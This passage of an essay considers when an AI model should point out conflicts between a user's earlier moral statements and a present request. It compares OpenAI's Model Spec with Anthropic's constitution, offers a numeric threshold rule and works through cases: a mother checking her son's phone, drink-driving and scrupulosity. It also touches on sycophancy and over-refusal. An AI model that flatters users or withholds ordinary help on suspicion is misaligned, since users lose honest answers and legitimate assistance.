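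One of the new examples is very close to the phone example. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news site's comparison of the October text with the previous one, describes a user who once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. GPT would break the rules by placing the order straight away, which ignores his earlier request, or by flatly refusing, which gives that request too much weight. It should ask whether he means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding.

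The cake is an easier case, though, because he asked for the reminder, he is the only person affected, and he would only miss a dessert if the assistant got it wrong. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which seems true of this one.

OpenAI's rule against sycophancy also leaves a gap. GPT should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a particular perspective, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that it shouldn't infer such a preference from what it thinks users want to hear. The rule covers a model that tells the mother her plan is fine. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that moves on to the phone settings without commenting on her plan, although people often take neutral replies as approval.

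Under the October version, GPT should also follow the social and professional norms of the situation and consider the other people a task affects, in this case the son. But some families treat checking a sixteen-year-old's phone as routine and others would see it as a betrayal, so GPT can't find the answer by looking up the norm.

Two further instructions favour silence. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should work what it knows about a user into its replies silently or naturally where it can. That makes sense for a user who likes short answers, but if GPT did the same with the mother's moral views, it might quietly steer her towards an open talk with her son. OpenAI was probably not thinking of moral views when it wrote the second instruction.

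It is unclear how much these rules affect real conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), generally favors good judgment over strict rules, partly because a narrow rule can teach a model something unintended. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. So the constitution has no rule about inconsistencies and asks Claude to weigh what the user wants now, the goals behind the request, standards the user hasn't mentioned, and the user's autonomy and wellbeing.

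Two of their examples come from programming. Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, since the user presumably wants the whole program to work. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it the user's way. Together, these examples suggest that Claude should tell the mother about the conflict once and then respect her decision.

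However, a programmer who asks for a fix has shown that she wants working code, while the mother hasn't shown that she wants consistent moral views. Askell and colleagues want Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear, but they also call some forms of moralizing disrespectful. Reminding the mother of her own principle could be an unwelcome truth or disrespectful moralizing, depending on how she takes it, and the constitution leaves Claude to judge which.

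It also limits what Claude should leave to her. Users have a right to decide about things "within their own life and purview", and her son's messages are only partly within hers. Claude acts on behalf of its users, but it should also give weight to the interests of other people, such as her son.

Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules make more sense when mistakes have severe consequences or when individual judgment may not be robust enough. Models' moral verdicts can depend on who tells the story and which consideration comes first, so by Anthropic's own standard there is a case for at least a simple rule on pointing out inconsistencies, such as quoting the user's words once without adding a verdict. A rule would also make it easier to check that the assistant treats users with opposite views alike.

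### Which of her wishes to follow

An assistant that defers to the mother still has to work out which of her wishes to defer to. Tonight she wants to read her son's messages, but in March she thought reading private messages was always wrong. She may also want to be a parent he can confide in, and she could fail at that either by spying on him or by not noticing that he is in trouble.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this difficulty the *Anchoring Problem*. Lang is writing about personalized AI advisers, which people would choose to use because they want to live better by their own standards. Such an adviser could "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she started with, but then it would keep quoting a rule she had outgrown. Or it could "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever values and aspirations she has at the moment, but then it might treat every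 lapse as a new value and never have anything to remind her of.

An AI adviser has to tell a lapse from a real change of values. When a user asks, for example, whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered, the adviser in Lang's design builds one model of the user as she is and another of the person she would like to be, then gives the advice most likely to bring the two closer. Lang acknowledges that people's ideas of who they want to be change, and are often incomplete, romanticized or contradictory. A mother, for example, may want never to pry and also never to miss a warning sign.

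Lang proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser discusses the question with the user. The adviser would confront her with gaps between what she says she values, what she aspires to value and what she does. Sometimes it would explicitly consider with her whether she is giving in to temptation or has changed her mind. It would have more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who decides for her. It wouldn't accept a radical change of course without a radical justification, such as a transformative experience.

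This last condition seems too strict for a general-purpose assistant. Lang points out that people may rewrite their wills, divorce and withdraw consent, and takes this as a sign that we accept changes of values as real. But people can usually do these things without proving that they have been transformed. The mother shouldn't have to prove that her change of mind is genuine before the assistant stops quoting her old view.

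OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, October version) has a simpler rule for instructions. A user's later instruction replaces an earlier one it contradicts, although the assistant should assume that earlier context still matters when this is plausible, given the time between messages. But the mother's sentence about private messages expressed a belief, not an instruction, and she doesn't withdraw a belief by asking for something that conflicts with it. The man who wanted help resisting sweets did give an instruction, which is why GPT may question him about the cake.

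The most defensible answer is that the assistant should defer to what the user wants now, though she may want to consider her earlier statements and her aspirations before deciding. An earlier statement is a better basis for a remark than an aspiration, because she can check her own words, whereas an aspiration is often only the assistant's guess. OpenAI now requires GPT to distinguish what users said from what it inferred, which supports this preference. The assistant has less reason to defer to her present wish if she has asked in advance to be held to a commitment, if someone else would suffer, or if she is not in a fit state to decide.

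### A rule with numbers

Whether the assistant should mention a conflict depends on whether the user invited it to, how closely the conflict bears on the task, how much is at stake, whether anyone else could be hurt, how confident the assistant is that the conflict is real, and what state the user is in. A simple rule shows how these factors interact. The assistant should speak if

pB > (1 − p)C + I

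where

- p is the chance that the conflict is real,
- B is the benefit of raising it if it is real,
- C is the cost of a mistaken remark,
- I is the cost of intruding, which the user pays whether or not the assistant is right.

Suppose p is 0.6, C is 4 and I is 1. The right-hand side is then 0.4 × 4 + 1, or 2.6. If B is 5, the left-hand side is 3.0 and the assistant should speak. If B is 2, the left-hand side is 1.2 and the assistant should stay silent.

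Rearranging the rule shows how confident the assistant has to be. It should speak only if p is greater than (C + I) ÷ (B + C):

| Situation | B | C | I | Speak only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Small benefit | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Small benefit, but the user asked for a check | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large benefit, with a remark that is easy to ignore | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.43 |
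| Benefit no greater than the cost of intruding | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 (never) |

If a user has asked the assistant to check their views for inconsistencies, pointing one out isn't intrusive, and mistakes do less harm because the user expects a few false alarms. A remark relevant to the user's task is more useful, because they can act on it immediately, and less intrusive, because they are already thinking about the subject. Speaking up has more benefit when the stakes are higher or other people are at risk. The user's state of mind can affect any of these benefits and harms. A frightened mother, for example, may have more to gain from a pause but also find an interruption harder to bear.

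The hypothetical assistant that was wrong in 47% of its remarks had a p of 0.53 whenever it flagged a conflict, so it should stay silent even in the first row. If it flagged only 5% of the conflicts that weren't real, p would rise to 0.82, which is well above the threshold in the first row but just below the one in the second.

### What the sum leaves out

The benefit, B, is an average over what the user might do, good or bad. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she changes her view or plan for the better, which is worth 10, and that otherwise she ignores the remark. B is then 5. If there is also a 30% chance that she gives up the better of her two commitments, at a loss of 10, B falls to 2 and the assistant should say nothing. Nobody knows these chances for a real user, so a precise answer would be misleading.

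The rule also leaves out any harm done by silence. If the mother takes silence as approval, the resulting harm should be added to B. With the figures above, a harm of more than about 2.3 would justify speaking even when the benefit is only 2.

Adding the benefits and harms into one total hides the fact that the mother bears the intrusion while much of the benefit may go to her son. It also treats "just the settings, please" as making the intrusion slightly worse, when she might reasonably think that her request settles whether the assistant may comment on her character.

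The rule also can't detect selective reminders, since each one could pass the test by itself. Nor does it account for repetition: a tenth remark in one evening is more tiresome than the first, even if all ten are equally accurate. The rule is most useful for checking a decision, because it shows which number would have to be different to change the decision.

### A user who asks for a consistency check

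A man writing a letter to his grown-up children to explain his will asks the assistant to look for contradictions. He writes that parents should treat their children equally, but he is leaving less to the daughter who moved abroad. The assistant should point this out because he asked and because his children will notice it too. It should do so even if it suspects that there is an explanation, such as money he gave her for a house.

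The assistant should still leave the answer to him, and it should say whether it has found an outright contradiction or only two passages that look odd together. His invitation covers only the letter, not everything he has told the assistant over the years.

A value pluralist could object that checking a father's letter for inconsistencies may harm him, even if he asked for the check. He wants to be fair to his children and also to reward the son who looked after him, and he may drop one of these aims just to make the letter tidier. He might also give the assistant's list of inconsistencies more authority than it deserves. These risks are a good reason to ask what he meant before suggesting a correction, but not to refuse the check, since he can keep both values and explain in the letter why they conflict.

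### The phone example

The assistant should mention the conflict to the mother once, before it gives any instructions, by repeating her earlier sentence alongside her plan. It should then let her decide whether her principle was too strong. It should speak up because the conflict bears directly on what she is about to do and her son can't speak for himself.

This assumes that the assistant has her actual words and can see that she was giving her own opinion. If it has only a stored note, or if the sentence comes from a complaint about her employer, it would do better to leave out the quotation and mention her son's privacy directly. If she writes that he is on his way to meet a stranger, it should help her reach him or the police and not bring up the inconsistency.

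The assistant can defer to the mother about what she believes and still decline to help her secretly read her son's messages. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking the law when it explains what its unbreakable rules are meant to prevent. The assistant could suggest that she ask her son to show her the messages.

The best argument for silence about the conflict is that the assistant can protect the boy without mentioning it, by giving every parent who asks about secret monitoring the same general warning. This warning wouldn't require any memory of earlier remarks and couldn't misrepresent her views, though she could dismiss it more easily than her own words. The choice is close, and the warning would be better if an experiment found that quoting people's own words added nothing to it.

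### A conflict that has nothing to do with the task

Suppose a man tells the assistant that buying clothes made in sweatshops is wrong. He later asks it to fix a formula in his household budget, which lists spending at a cheap clothing shop he has criticised. The assistant should fix the formula without mentioning the shop. It doesn't know what he bought or for whom, and he can't undo last month's shopping.

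Someone could answer with Anthropic's example of the programmer. If Claude mentions a second bug because the user wants her program to work, it could mention the shop because the man presumably wants to live by his values. He may also never ask for help with shopping, so an assistant that waits for a relevant request might never mention it.

Both points have some force, and if the assistant stays silent, the man may miss something he would have wanted to know. But the second bug is in the program the user asked for help with, and she will rarely dispute that it is a bug. The man showed the assistant his spending to get his sums right. If the assistant used it to judge him, he might reasonably stop showing it anything. If he asked how to spend his money more ethically, the assistant should mention the shop.

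### A one-sided speech

A student asks for help with a debate speech arguing that doctors should never go on strike. Last week she told the assistant that she had supported her sister, a junior doctor, in going on strike. The assistant should not bring up that earlier remark. In a school debate the organisers often choose which side people argue, so the speech is weak evidence of what she believes. OpenAI's rules also allow users to ask explicitly for a particular perspective.

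Pointing out a contradiction within the speech, however, is part of helping her with it. If she argues on one page that patients' safety outweighs everything, and on the next that hospitals may cut staff to save money, her opponents will notice.

The case is harder if the speaker is a politician who privately supports doctors' strikes but will tell voters that he has always opposed them. An assistant that stays silent is then arguably helping him deceive voters. But the objection is to the lie, and it would be just as strong if his private views were consistent. The assistant should decline to write the false claim about his past views. It can still help him make the best case against strikes, as human speechwriters do for positions they may not share.

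### Danger to someone else

Suppose a grandfather has told the assistant that drinking and driving is unforgivable. One evening he mentions that he has had four beers and asks for the quickest route home with his grandchildren in the car. The assistant should speak up and not leave the decision to him. It should ask whether he is driving. If he is, it should tell him not to drive, withhold the route and offer to help him find a taxi.

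When a user who has condemned drink-driving is about to drive drunk and put children in danger, an assistant can object without being sure that he is being inconsistent. The children would be in the same danger if he had always thought drink-driving was fine. Reminding him of his principle might help if he hesitates, but an assistant that began with the reminder could end up discussing whether he is a hypocrite while he gets ready to drive.

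The assistant should ask before it withholds the route, because it is guessing that the man will drive drunk. His wife may be driving, or he may have had the beers at lunch. A company that lets its model withhold ordinary help on a suspicion will wrongly obstruct many innocent people. Answering the question takes him a few seconds, a small delay when a crash could kill his grandchildren. If he says that his wife is driving, the assistant should give him the route and drop the subject.

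### A user with obsessive moral guilt

Some people have *scrupulosity*, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which they are tormented by the fear that they have done something wrong. They may go over small acts for hours and repeatedly ask for reassurance. The reassurance calms them briefly but tends to keep the fear returning.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for the fifth time tonight whether she lied when she told a colleague that she was fine. The assistant notices that she excused her brother for saying the same thing. It should not point this out, even though the inconsistency may well be real and mentioning it looks like a kind way to suggest that she be as gentle with herself as with him. She could easily find a difference between the two cases and start again. The assistant should tell her that it has already answered, that going over the question doesn't seem to be helping,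 and that a therapist who treats obsessive-compulsive disorder could help. An invitation normally counts in favour of speaking, but here asking for another check may be part of the problem.

Many people would object that a chatbot can't diagnose anyone, and that treating a conscientious woman as ill is more insulting than any remark about her consistency. Anthropic's warning about recommending professional help by reflex also applies. The assistant should therefore respond to the repetition and distress it can see, without naming a disorder she hasn't mentioned. Someone who asks once whether she was dishonest should get an ordinary answer. This approach fits what Askell and colleagues want from Claude, which is to attend to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. Continuing to answer an unwell user could make her worse, while a healthy user whom the assistant misjudged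 would miss one more discussion of a white lie.

### A business assistant with a narrow purpose

If a woman tells an airline's booking assistant that flying for pleasure is wrong, and later in the chat asks for two tickets to Lisbon for a holiday, the assistant should book them without comment. She came to buy tickets, and the airline doesn't provide the assistant to discuss customers' moral views.

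Both developers give businesses a good deal of control over such products. In a 2024 example from OpenAI, a company sets up a maths tutor that gives only hints, and the model sticks to hints even when the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a business's reasonable decisions about its product without asking for a justification.

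However, the airline profits from the assistant's silence. OpenAI argued in its 2025 version that companies with overly restrictive rules for their users would be less competitive, but a customer can't hold a missing reminder against the airline if she doesn't know the assistant noticed anything. Competition could even favour the company whose assistant never prompts customers to reconsider.

This is tolerable for a holiday flight, since people know that a shop wants to sell them things. It would not be tolerable on a betting site if a man has written that he promised his wife to stop betting and has asked the assistant to remind him. Like the man who asked for help with sweets, he has given an instruction, and he could lose far more. If the site won't let its assistant remind him, the assistant should at least tell him that it can't, so he can ask someone else.
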